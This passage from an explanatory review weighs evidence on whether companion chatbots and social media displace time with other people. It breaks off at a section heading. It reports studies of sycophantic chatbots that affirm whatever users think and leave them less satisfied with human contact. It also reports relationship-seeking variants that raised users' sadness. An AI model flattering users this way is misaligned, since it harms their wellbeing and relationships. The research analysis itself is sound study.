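The results of this experiment and the 2018 Facebook study seem to conflict on whether leaving social media gives people more time with others. Hall's experiment had a far smaller sample and could have missed a modest gain. But the Facebook study relied on survey questions about time use, and people who know they have given something up may expect to have become more sociable, which could affect their answers. In Hall's study, about two-thirds of the participants who commented on their social lives said they had communicated more while abstaining, but the diaries did not show an increase. Few people made such comments, and some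 may have meant texts or calls, which the diaries did not separate from other socialising. A deactivation study needs both diaries and a large sample to settle the question.

### When only one person leaves

Hall and colleagues point out that giving up a habit may not reveal what it originally replaced. For example, someone might stop playing cards with a group when she joins Facebook, and the group might then break up. If she later deactivates her account, she cannot return to the game and may browse the news instead. A researcher would then conclude that Facebook had displaced news browsing rather than the card game.

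When an experiment takes one person off social media, their friends stay on it, so the experiment can underestimate how much social media reduces time together. Suppose two friends meet on any evening when both feel like going out, and social media lowers each friend's chance of feeling that way from 50% to 40%. If both use it, they meet on 40% × 40% = 16% of evenings. If neither does, they meet on 50% × 50% = 25%. If only one of them leaves, they meet on 50% × 40% = 20%. The experiment would measure a gain of 4 percentage points, less than half of the 9-point reduction caused by social media.

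Deactivation experiments can also err in the opposite direction, by overstating how much Facebook brings friends together. If friends send all their invitations through Facebook, a person who leaves will miss some of them and see people less, even if the friends met just as often when they used the telephone. Some of Hall's participants did feel less in touch with friends and family while abstaining.

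Studies of broadband rollouts capture more of these shared effects because a faulty network affects whole neighbourhoods at once. Researchers could also capture them in deactivation experiments by paying entire groups of friends to leave together and comparing them with groups that stay. People who give up chatbots should be less likely to miss invitations than people who leave social media, because friends do not use chatbots to reach each other. But friends who still spend their evenings talking to chatbots would be no easier to meet.

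## Experiments that give people a chatbot

Companion AI is less widespread than social media, so researchers can still run experiments that give it to people who don't already use it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults in which 33% had turned to AI for company or comfort in the previous year, but only 4% did so every day.

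### What the comparison group does

A fall in loneliness among people given a chatbot is hard to interpret without a comparison group. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a pilot programme in New York that gave nearly 1,000 older adults a chatbot and reported that they became less lonely. Regression to the mean could explain such a fall if people joined when they were unusually lonely.

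Even in a randomised experiment, the meaning of the result depends on what the other group does.

| What the other group does | What the difference between the groups shows |
|---|---|
| Carries on as usual | The effect of adding a chatbot to ordinary life, including the time it takes up |
| Spends the same time alone on something else | Whether a chatbot affects people differently from another solitary activity |
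| Talks to a person | Whether a chatbot works as well as human contact |
| Uses a different chatbot | The effect of the chatbot's design or of the topics people discuss |

Suppose that any new solitary habit of 10 minutes a day reduces the time people spend with others by 1 minute, and that using a chatbot for those 10 minutes reduces it by 2 more because the chatbot meets some of their need to talk. An experiment that compares the chatbot with usual life would find a loss of 3 minutes, a displacement ratio of 0.3. If the comparison group played word games for 10 minutes instead, the difference would be only 2 minutes. If both groups used chatbots that met the need to talk equally well, there would be no difference, even though both groups spent less time with others than before.

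### Relief after a single session

The most favourable results for chatbots come from short sessions. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) compared talking to an AI companion with talking to another person, using other media and doing nothing. Talking to the companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching YouTube videos. People underestimated how much the companion would help. Hermann, a marketing professor quoted by Schoenberger, described the findings as rigorous causal evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness".

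People can feel less lonely after talking to a chatbot each day without becoming less lonely in the long run. The table gives invented loneliness scores, from 0 to 100, for three people who talk to a chatbot daily for four weeks.

| Person | Day 1, before | Day 1, after | Day 28, before | Day 28, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 50 | 43 | 50 | 43 |
| Beth | 50 | 43 | 40 | 33 |
| Carlos | 50 | 43 | 56 | 49 |

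Suppose each chatbot session lowers the loneliness scores of Amir, Beth and Carlos by 7 points. By the next day, Amir is as lonely as he was before the session, while Beth is becoming less lonely over time and Carlos more lonely. To detect these differences, researchers have to compare the scores taken before each session. They also have to compare any change with that of people who had no chatbot.

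Relief after a session is also weak evidence of how chatbots affect relationships. Someone who feels better after talking to a chatbot may no longer want to call a friend, or may be more willing to. To find out which, researchers would have to record what people did next.

### Replika against word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least 10 minutes a day over three weeks. Participants uploaded screenshots to prove they had done so, and both groups averaged 6.6 days a week. The analysis covered the 155 people who finished, 78 in the Replika group and 77 in the games group.

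The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in "social health" (which included feelings of belonging and satisfaction with social activities) or in how they thought their daily task had affected their relationships. With groups of this size, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.45 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed modest benefits or harms.

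The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two (1.94 against 1.49). By the end of the third week, the difference was no longer significant. Using a chatbot might make people want more company, which could lead them to see more of their friends, or it might leave them unsatisfied. The earlier differences could also be due to chance, because Guingrich and Graziano compared the groups on five measures at several points.

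The researchers also looked for a mechanism using mediation analysis, which estimates whether one thing affects another through a third by multiplying the strengths of the two links. In the Replika group, people who wanted more company at the start tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike (a coefficient of 0.54), and people who saw it as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their social lives (0.30). The product is an indirect effect of 0.16, with an uncertainty range of 0.03 to 0.33.

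Guingrich and Graziano conclude that seeing a chatbot as humanlike is a key mechanism by which it affects human relationships, and that this may be cause for concern. One reason to doubt this is that they randomly assigned who got Replika, but not who wanted company or who found Replika humanlike, so the analysis has the same selection problem as an ordinary survey.

The outcome measure is also odd. Participants rated how harmful or helpful their daily task had been to their social lives, from 1 to 7, but the researchers used only the distance from the neutral score of 4, so the most harmful and most helpful ratings counted the same. When the researchers kept the direction of the ratings, people who found Replika more humanlike reported more positive effects, but their social health scores were no different.

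People in the word-game group who saw the games as humanlike, perhaps because they thought of them as an opponent, also reported larger effects on their social lives. The coefficient was 0.31, almost the same as for Replika. Word games are unlikely to affect friendships by seeming human. A simpler explanation is that some people give stronger answers to any question about their daily task.

### A stranger against a supportive chatbot

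Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues compared a chatbot with a human texting partner, which is a harder test than word games for a product meant to provide company. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes the experiment, which involved 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal. The chatbot reduced loneliness no more than the journal did. Only the students who texted a fellow student became less lonely, by around 9% according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026).

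This differs from the single-session result, in which the chatbot matched a person. Both findings could hold if the relief a chatbot gives soon fades. Metko, summarising the experiment, suggests that AI may be a good choice for lifting mood immediately, while human relationships do more against loneliness over time. A fellow student can also become a friend or introduce someone to other people, which new students have unusually good reasons to want. The benefit might be smaller for people with settled social lives.

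With about 99 students in each group, the study could reliably detect a difference between the chatbot and the journal only if it was about 0.4 standard deviations or larger. The chatbot may therefore have had a small benefit that the study missed. A significant improvement in one group but not in another also does not prove that the groups differ. For instance, if loneliness fell by 9% with a fellow student and by 5% with a chatbot, only the first fall might be statistically significant, even though the 4-point difference could easily be due to chance.

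The experiment is useful to a university deciding whether to offer new students a chatbot or a texting partner. It is less useful for measuring displacement, because few students who talk to a chatbot would otherwise have texted a random stranger. They might have called a parent, watched a film or gone to bed.

### One chatbot against another

Several of the larger experiments gave every main group a chatbot and varied what it was like. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

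The researchers detected no significant effect of these conditions on loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. Each type of voice or conversation had about 327 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. But every group used a chatbot, so if ChatGPT had made everyone lonelier by the same amount, these comparisons would not have shown it.

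People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever their assigned condition. Researchers assigned the conditions at random but not the amount of use, so heavier use may not have caused the worse outcomes. For instance, someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more. To learn whether heavier use is harmful, researchers would have to assign different amounts of use at random.

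Kirk and colleagues varied how much a chatbot behaved as though it wanted a relationship. They used a "steering vector", a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to shift its replies towards a particular style. Adding it made the model joke, express feelings and show interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers used five strengths, from strongly relationship-avoiding to strongly relationship-seeking. The same 2,028 British adults talked to their assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

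At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Over the month, these versions increased sadness at the end of each week's conversations by an average of 6 points, and that sadness grew over time. People who used them also said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points (3.2 to 8.5). Moderately relationship-seeking versions had the largest effects, and the most extreme version put some people off.

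None of this had a detectable effect on people's social health, a measure that combined loneliness with the strength of their social networks. The difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions was 0.04 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of −0.02 to 0.10. Relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood more during a conversation, but that benefit also shrank over the month. A developer that compared the models after a single conversation would overestimate how much users would later like the relationship-seeking one.

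These results also bear on Guingrich and Graziano's proposed mechanism. The relationship-seeking versions shifted people's view of the chatbot from tool toward friend by 14 points out of 100 and made AI seem more conscious by 11 points. If humanlike chatbots changed people's social lives mainly because they seemed human, social health should have changed too, but it did not, at least within a month.

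The same experiment randomly assigned people to discuss either their personal lives or British politics. Those who discussed their personal lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.11). To find out whether personal conversations did harm or political ones did good, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had used the chatbot only once. Emotional health was better in the politics group than among these one-time users, and about the same in the personal group. This comparison is weaker than the others because people were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

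*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, with 3,075 people in total, of sycophantic chatbots, which affirm whatever the user thinks. In the first, 228 people said they wanted understanding and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, and those who got the sycophantic one felt more understood and validated by it.

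The third study came closest to testing what happens after a comforting conversation. Its 592 participants named someone they would normally ask for advice, then discussed their problem with a chatbot. Those who had the sycophantic version were more likely to feel they had talked the problem through enough (*d* = 0.26, where *d* is a difference in standard deviations). They also expected to need more effort to make the other person understand (*d* = 0.18). This is what functional equivalence predicts, since people whose need has been met have less reason to turn to a friend. But the researchers did not follow up to see whether participants talked to the person they had named.

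In the fourth study, which lasted three weeks, researchers assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal topics. By the end, people with the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral version, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 (*d* = 0.20). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others (*d* = −0.03).

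On these figures, a sycophantic chatbot can affect the quality of human contact without displacing it. However, the comparison cannot show whether the sycophantic version lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. The group without a chatbot could have helped, but the researchers asked about social time and satisfaction during the three weeks, and that group completed only the first and last surveys.

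Dropout also makes comparisons with the group without a chatbot harder. About 16% of people with a chatbot failed to complete all 12 sessions, while 10% of those without one failed to complete both surveys. Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference in dropout between conditions, but their test statistic fits a comparison of three groups, so the test probably covered only the three chatbots. If the four groups began at equal size, chance would rarely produce a gap this large between people with and without a chatbot. The gap may arise because completing 12 conversations is more demanding than answering two surveys.

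The effects on the study's main outcomes were no larger among people with weaker social networks, which supports neither "rich get richer" nor "social compensation". In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Offering people a choice of personalities may therefore do little to reduce any harm sycophancy causes.

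### A month of personal conversations

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, by Fréget, Reshef and Senik, reports the best test of displacement so far. The experiment randomly assigned half of 12,365 French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The assignment substantially increased how much people used AI for social and emotional purposes, so the experiment avoided the problem that ruined HomeNet's second study, in which most of the control group went online too.

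Osmonbekov reports that people assigned to talk to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family, even though they found the conversations pleasant. This is direct evidence of displacement, from a far larger sample than in any of the other experiments. The finding about meals is informative because the American Time Use Survey's figure for socialising would not show a loss of shared meals.

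The researchers decided in advance to study both how lonely people felt and how isolated they were. Their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), is dated two days before the start date in the trial's registry entry, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*. So they could not have searched many outcomes and reported the most alarming ones, as researchers can with large surveys of social media.

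The result could still be due more to the personal topics than to the AI. Thinking about one's problems every day for a month may be bad for anyone. Fréget told Osmonbekov that talking to AI might sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", making people slightly less inclined to go out or call someone. Kirk and colleagues found that personal conversations did a small amount of harm compared with political ones, which fits this explanation. A third group that wrote about its problems in a journal for the same amount of time would help to separate the effect of the topics from the effect of the AI.

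Differential attrition is another risk, because one group had a daily task and the other had none. If busy, sociable people were more likely to abandon the task and skip the final survey, those left in the AI group would look more isolated even if the AI had no effect. Fréget and colleagues cite a method for this problem by the economist David Lee. Suppose 90% of the control group and 80% of the AI group answer the final survey. Researchers remove the most sociable ninth of the remaining controls, so that both groups have lost the same share, and calculate the effect. They then put those people back, remove the least sociable ninth and calculate it again. The true effect should lie between the two results, apart from sampling error, as long as being assigned to AI never made anyone more likely to respond.

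Low mood could also have biased the AI group's answers about contact, as it may bias reports of social media use. Meals are probably easier to count than hours, but a time diary would be more convincing than a count of either.

### Could the experiments have detected a loss of contact?

Most of the experiments were poorly suited to detecting displacement. De Freitas, Guingrich and Graziano, and Li mainly report how people felt. Kirk and colleagues used a short questionnaire on social networks, but it asked how many relatives and friends people hear from and can rely on, so someone who saw the same friends for 10 fewer minutes a day would give the same answers.

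The other three experiments asked participants about contact more directly. The table shows roughly the smallest loss of contact that each would have an 80% chance of detecting if daily contact has a standard deviation of 60 minutes. Adjusting for participants' initial contact would allow all three to detect smaller losses.

| Experiment | Main comparison | People per group | Smallest loss reliably detectable |
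|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Different ways of using ChatGPT | 327 | 13 minutes a day |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic and neutral chatbots | 341 | 13 minutes a day |
| Fréget and colleagues | AI conversations and usual life | 6,180 | 3 minutes a day |

If people talk to a chatbot for 10 minutes a day and it displaces contact at the rate suggested by the 1965 television diaries, they will lose just under 2 minutes of contact a day. None of the three experiments could reliably detect a loss that small. The first two would probably miss the loss even if every minute with the chatbot replaced a minute with a friend. They also compared chatbots that may have taken up similar amounts of time. Their null results are therefore almost no evidence against displacement.

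The French experiment found a loss of contact, which suggests that the loss was larger than 2 minutes a day or that the survey measured contact more precisely than the table assumes. If a 10-minute conversation with the chatbot reduced contact by 3 minutes, the displacement ratio would be 0.3, well above the figure for television. A ratio that high would be hard to explain by the time the conversations took alone, and would suggest that they changed how much people wanted company.

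All these experiments lasted a month or less, which is too short to detect a later recovery like those seen in Videotown and HomeNet. Kirk and colleagues found that people's enjoyment and attachment moved in opposite directions within four weeks, so even the direction of a longer-term effect is hard to predict from the first few sessions.

Chatbots are also changing quickly. Ibrahim and colleagues used a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Kirk and colleagues used Llama 3.1, an open model they describe as far smaller than the leading systems. A better chatbot might give people more help with organising their social lives, or it might be a more tempting replacement for human company.

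### Assigned use and chosen use

People in these experiments talked to a chatbot because researchers asked them to, often for money. Guingrich and Graziano, for example, paid a weekly bonus of up to $10 for regular use. People who choose to use a chatbot may use it quite differently. Someone who talks to one at two in the morning, while her friends are asleep, doesn't lose time with them. If an experiment requires her to talk to it every day, she may do so after work, when she would otherwise have called her sister, and the experiment would then overstate displacement.

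These experiments could also understate displacement. Most people recruited from the general population have little interest in an AI companion, and they may use it for the assigned 10 minutes and then forget about it. The people most likely to replace a friend with a chatbot are probably those who seek one out and talk to it for hours, and an average over everyone else is weak evidence about them.

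Surveys of people who already use companion AI avoid this artificiality, but they bring back selection bias, which only randomisation removes. In Fang and colleagues' study of 981 people, the randomised comparisons showed no significant effects, but people who chose to use the chatbot heavily had consistently worse outcomes. An observational study of the same people could have reported only the second result.

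Researchers could combine the advantages of both by recruiting people who already want an AI companion and randomly assigning them to start now or wait six months. Participants would use the chatbot as they liked, without a daily quota or assigned topics. The main difficulty, as in HomeNet's second study, would be keeping the control group from starting early, since most people could easily download a similar app.

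## Studies that follow people who already use companion AI

Studies of people who chose to use companion AI differ in how well they deal with selection and reverse causation. How well they do so depends largely on how often the researchers questioned participants and what they asked each time.

### What a single survey can show

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. People who said companionship was their main reason scored 0.48 lower on well-being than other users, on what appears to be a seven-point scale. The association was also negative when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbots (−0.32) or from chat histories that 237 participants donated (−0.27).

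Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Asking only about the main reason would have missed most of the people who described their chatbot this way.

More intensive use of any kind went with higher well-being (0.27). However, only one of the seven questions on the intensity scale is about how much time people spend with chatbots. Others are about whether they are proud to tell people about their use, or would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared. Contented people may answer such questions more enthusiastically without using chatbots more than others do.

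The lower well-being of companionship users could come entirely from reverse causation. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and that half of the lonely people start using an AI companion, compared with a quarter of the others. Suppose also that the companion has no effect on anyone. Of the 300 users, 100 (33%) would be lonely, and of the 700 non-users, 100 (14%) would be. In a survey, users would be more than twice as likely as non-users to be lonely.

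Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that low well-being may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots. Diyi Yang, who leads the lab, was less cautious in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), saying that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The survey could not show this because it did not measure how lonely people were before they started using the chatbots.

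The survey gave little support to social compensation. People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, but companionship use was associated with lower well-being about equally among people with many close ties and people with few.

The Gallup survey of 15- to 22-year-olds in 16 countries has the same limits. Respondents who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gault quotes the researchers as saying they could not tell whether loneliness led to AI use, AI use affected social life, or other circumstances explained both.

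Of the respondents, 33% used AI as a companion and only about 7% had no strong in-person friendship, so at least 79% of the companion users must have had one. Gallup also found that digital friendships complemented in-person ones, but these were friendships with other people, not with AI.

### Four surveys in a year

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least one of the four surveys and 979 answered all four. Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots socially over the past four months, such as for conversation, company or advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% had done so in each survey.

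Researchers who survey the same people several times can compare each person with their own usual level instead of with other people. The table gives invented figures for two people.

| | Survey 1 | Survey 2 | Survey 3 | Survey 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina's chatbot use, days a month | 10 | 14 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Dina's isolation, from 1 to 7 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Erik's chatbot use, days a month | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
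| Erik's isolation, from 1 to 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Dina uses chatbots more than Erik and feels more isolated, but that could be because she is shy. The within-person comparison ignores this difference and looks at how each of them felt after using chatbots more than usual. Dina used them more than usual at survey 2 and felt more isolated than usual at survey 3. Erik showed the same pattern at surveys 3 and 4. If many people show this pattern, permanent traits such as shyness cannot explain it.

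Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. Increased use also predicted greater isolation at the next survey. The HomeNet team found no sign that lonely people went on to use the internet more, so reverse causation seems to be a bigger problem in research on companion AI.

Folk and Dunn also asked about major events, including moves, break-ups and new babies, and found that these did not predict more chatbot use. But a list of major events would not include a slowly fading friendship, which might lead someone to turn to a chatbot in March and feel isolated by July.

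### Two measures of loneliness, two answers

The finding that chatbot use predicted isolation came from a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt. Folk and Dunn also used a broader measure of social connection. On this measure too, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

In *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* (Association for Psychological Science), Dunn suggests that the broader measure reflects a stable self-image, which a few months of chatbot use would be unlikely to change. Someone may say that she felt isolated over the past four months but still describe herself as a person with good friends. If Dunn is right, the single question is better for detecting short-term effects, and the broader measure is better for showing whether they last.

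Chance is another possible explanation. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. The two results may not conflict, because their estimates could be close together. A new study should name its main loneliness measure in advance.

Neither measure records time spent with other people, so neither can show displacement.

### Character.AI users a year later

In their follow-up study of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people. They surveyed 1,182 users at baseline and 439 of them again about a year later. They also measured how intensely people used chatbots, how far they used them for companionship, and how readily they confided in them. By the second survey, 108 people had stopped using chatbots, and the researchers counted their engagement as zero.

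Of the 331 people who continued, 173 described their chatbots in terms of companionship at baseline and 217 did a year later. People may therefore start using a chatbot for fun and come to treat it as a friend.

The researchers tested whether heavy users had lower well-being because they spent less time with people. This is a mediation analysis, like the one in Guingrich and Graziano's Replika study, and it has several steps:

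1. People who used chatbots more intensively at baseline also did so a year later (β = 0.42).
2. People who used them more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person (β = −0.17).
3. People who spent more time with others in person had higher well-being (β = 0.14), after adjusting for their well-being at baseline and their chatbot use.

Multiplying the coefficients from steps 2 and 3 gives the indirect association, −0.17 × 0.14 = −0.024, which the paper rounds to −0.02. The model therefore predicts that a person whose chatbot use is one standard deviation more intensive than another's will have well-being 0.024 standard deviations lower because they spend less time with people. That difference would move someone from the 50th percentile of well-being to roughly the 49th.

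The table shows the same calculation for all three kinds of engagement. The "remaining association" is the part of the link between current engagement and well-being that is not accounted for by time spent with people.

| | Intensity | Companionship | Confiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement and in-person time | −0.17 | −0.14 | −0.15 |
| In-person time and well-being | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Indirect association (product) | −0.024 | −0.021 | −0.023 |
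| Remaining association | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Indirect share of the total | 28% | 30% | 31% |

In Zhang and colleagues' figures, lower in-person interaction accounts for only about 30% of the links between engagement and well-being, although they conclude that it "mainly explained" them. The remaining associations were not statistically significant, but they were more than twice as large as those explained by lower in-person interaction.

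### Did chatbots reduce the time with people?

The mediation analysis assumes that chatbot use reduces time with people, which then reduces well-being. But the researchers measured in-person time only in the second survey, along with current chatbot use and well-being, so they could not tell whether anyone's in-person time had fallen.

Suppose that for years Farah has spent half an hour a day with other people and George has spent two hours. Farah now uses Character.AI for two hours a day and George for ten minutes. Neither has changed their social life since they started using it, but together they show the pattern in step 2. Asking about their in-person time at baseline would have shown that it hadn't changed.

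The coefficient cannot indicate the direction of causation either. In a regression with only two standardised variables, it is the same whichever one is treated as the cause. The study's models also adjust for things like age and relationship status, so swapping the two variables would change the figure somewhat, but −0.17 is about as compatible with isolated people turning to chatbots as with chatbot use making people more isolated.

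A third event, such as losing an office job, could also produce every link in the chain. The question about in-person time covered classmates and co-workers as well as friends and family, so someone who loses an office job will suddenly report far less of it. That person may also have more time for chatbots and will probably be less happy. Adjusting for well-being a year earlier would not remove the effect of a job loss since then.

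The answer options for that question were also coarse, ranging from "less than 10 minutes per day" to "more than 3 hours per day", so a person whose contact fell from eight hours to four would give the same answer both times. The published results don't include the standard deviation of the responses, so readers cannot calculate a displacement ratio from them.

Audio recordings can measure conversation more precisely. The Association for Psychological Science describes an analysis of 22 studies in which more than 2,000 people carried devices that recorded short samples of their day. Each year from 2005 to 2019, people spoke an average of 338 fewer words a day than the year before. A study of companion AI would have to separate words spoken to people from words spoken to voice chatbots.

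The measures of well-being and in-person time also overlap, because three of the six well-being questions asked about loneliness, belonging and support from others. Some of the association in step 3 may therefore come from people describing their social lives in both measures.

The best evidence on timing comes from chatbot use at baseline, measured a year before the outcome. None of the three kinds of baseline engagement had a significant direct association with later well-being (β = −0.03 to −0.04). These estimates adjust for engagement at the second survey, so they exclude any harm from continued use. Still, the clearest negative associations involved current use, which could mean that unhappy people were turning to chatbots at the time or that chatbots had a harmful effect that wore off within months.

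### Corrections for dropout and timing

About 63% of the original participants did not take the second survey, but few of them seem to have refused. Nearly 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. That left about 478 people to contact, and 439 (92%) responded.

People who used chatbots intensively at baseline were less likely to return for the second survey, as were people with higher well-being, so comparing the average scores from the two surveys is misleading. For example, average belonging was 4.50 at baseline and 3.82 a year later, but the first figure covers all 1,182 people and the second only the 439 who returned. Some or all of the drop could be due to happier people leaving the study.

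Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction to reduce this kind of bias. They estimated how likely each person was to return, based on that person's baseline answers and record on Prolific. They then added a term to their models that is larger for people who seemed unlikely to return. People who returned despite seeming unlikely to give some idea of what the missing people were like.

The correction works best if the researchers know something that affects whether people return but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. The number of tasks people had completed on Prolific strongly predicted whether they returned. But people who complete many online tasks may also spend more time at home alone, which would make task count a poor choice for a study of in-person contact. Returning participants who had seemed unlikely to return spent more time with other people (β = 0.18 in the intensity model).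 This may mean that the people who left were more sociable, or that the correction picked up a link between online work and isolation.

The researchers also checked whether it mattered that they had measured chatbot use and well-being at the same time. They simulated chatbot use between the surveys by mixing each person's baseline and follow-up answers in different proportions and adding random noise. The association with well-being stayed negative but weakened as the baseline answers got more weight. The simulation adds no data on what people did during the year, and it cannot show whether time with people fell before or after chatbot use rose.

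Finally, they repeated the analysis without the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots. The link between intensity and in-person time was almost the same (β = −0.16), so it did not come from counting these people as zero. The remaining association between intensity and well-being grew to −0.11, so in-person time can account for even less of the total.

Another study could easily avoid most of these problems. Researchers could survey people at least three times, asking each time about time with friends and family separately from time at work. They could then test whether greater chatbot use at the first survey predicts a fall in contact by the second, and whether that fall predicts lower well-being at the third.

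### Reddit posts before and after Replika

Public posts can show how people wrote before they had an AI companion, without relying on their memory. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), Yunhao Yuan and colleagues at Aalto University in Finland studied the Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 Replika users. They compared each person's language in the year before and the year after their first mention of using Replika, and used similar Reddit users as comparison groups to account for changes that affected everyone.

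*AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, from the Finnish research institute HIIT, reports that after mentioning Replika, users wrote more about relationships, and their posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of the comparison groups. HIIT calls the research one of the first causal, long-term studies of how AI companions affect mental health.

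That description is too strong, because the comparison works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without Replika. The researchers also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, who often said they had turned to one when they were lonely, grieving or going through a breakup. If someone downloads Replika the week after a divorce, her posts will probably become sadder whether or not the app affects her. A comparison user who wrote similar posts the year before may not have got divorced.

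Changes in what people post may also differ from changes in how they feel. A person who joins a forum about AI companions may write about loneliness because others there discuss it. Researchers could check for this by excluding posts in such forums and seeing whether the person's language changed elsewhere on Reddit.

The posts are not a measure of how much time users spent with other people. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, said that AI companions make human relationships seem more demanding, and that "over time, people stop reaching out". This would be displacement, but the interviews are weak evidence of it because they had no comparison group and included only people who were still using a companion.

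### Sorting users into types

In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) looked for differences between users by surveying 404 people who had used companion chatbots at least weekly for a month or more. Usage did not directly predict loneliness. Their statistical model explained about half of the variation in loneliness, using factors such as neuroticism, social network size and problematic chatbot use.

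The researchers then sorted people with similar answers into seven groups using an algorithm called k-means clustering. Some users seemed to have gained social confidence, while others seemed at risk of becoming more isolated. But k-means produces however many groups researchers specify, even if people differ only by degree. Liu and colleagues chose seven partly because it did well on statistical checks and partly because the groups were easy to interpret.

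The groups also cannot show who benefits from chatbots. The researchers set out to define them partly by how lonely people were, so the groups would differ in loneliness even if chatbots had no effect. To find out which users benefit, researchers would have to sort people before they start using a chatbot and then track how each group's social life changes.

Experiments can test some of the benefits that users describe. Several of the people Yuan's team interviewed used their companion to practise difficult conversations, such as one with a supervisor at work. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn in which participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the others talked to an AI about something irrelevant. Those who prepared were more likely to later have the conversation with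 the real person. This is evidence of complementarity for one specific use, but a single extra conversation is little evidence of how much time people spend together over a year.

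## Experiments and product changes that take AI away

Researchers can also study what happens when people who already use AI lose it. In 2026, one team paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks. Companies have created similar situations without meaning to, by removing features, shutting out younger users or retiring a model.

### Stopping is not the reverse of starting

Adoption experiments measure the first weeks of a new habit, while withdrawal experiments, such as the Facebook deactivation studies, interrupt an established one. The two produce the same results only if people form and drop these habits quickly.

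Suppose Nadia spends 70 minutes a day with other people before she starts using an AI assistant. A month later she spends 69. After two years she has stopped asking friends and colleagues for help, and she spends 60. She then gives up the assistant for two weeks but gets back only to 64, because some of the people she used to ask have moved away. If nothing else affected her social life, the assistant had reduced her time with other people by 10 minutes a day. An adoption experiment would have measured a loss of 1 minute, and a withdrawal experiment a loss of 4.

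Taking AI away can also exaggerate how much human contact it had displaced. A programmer who has relied on an assistant for two years may be out of practice, and without it may need more help from colleagues than before the assistant existed.

Adoption experiments are also becoming harder to run. Dora Zhao, who led the ChatGPT experiment, told Dolan that AI assistants were already "quite common" when the team began planning it (*A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, 2026). As people who have never used an assistant become rarer, they are likely to resemble everyone else less.

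### Two weeks without ChatGPT

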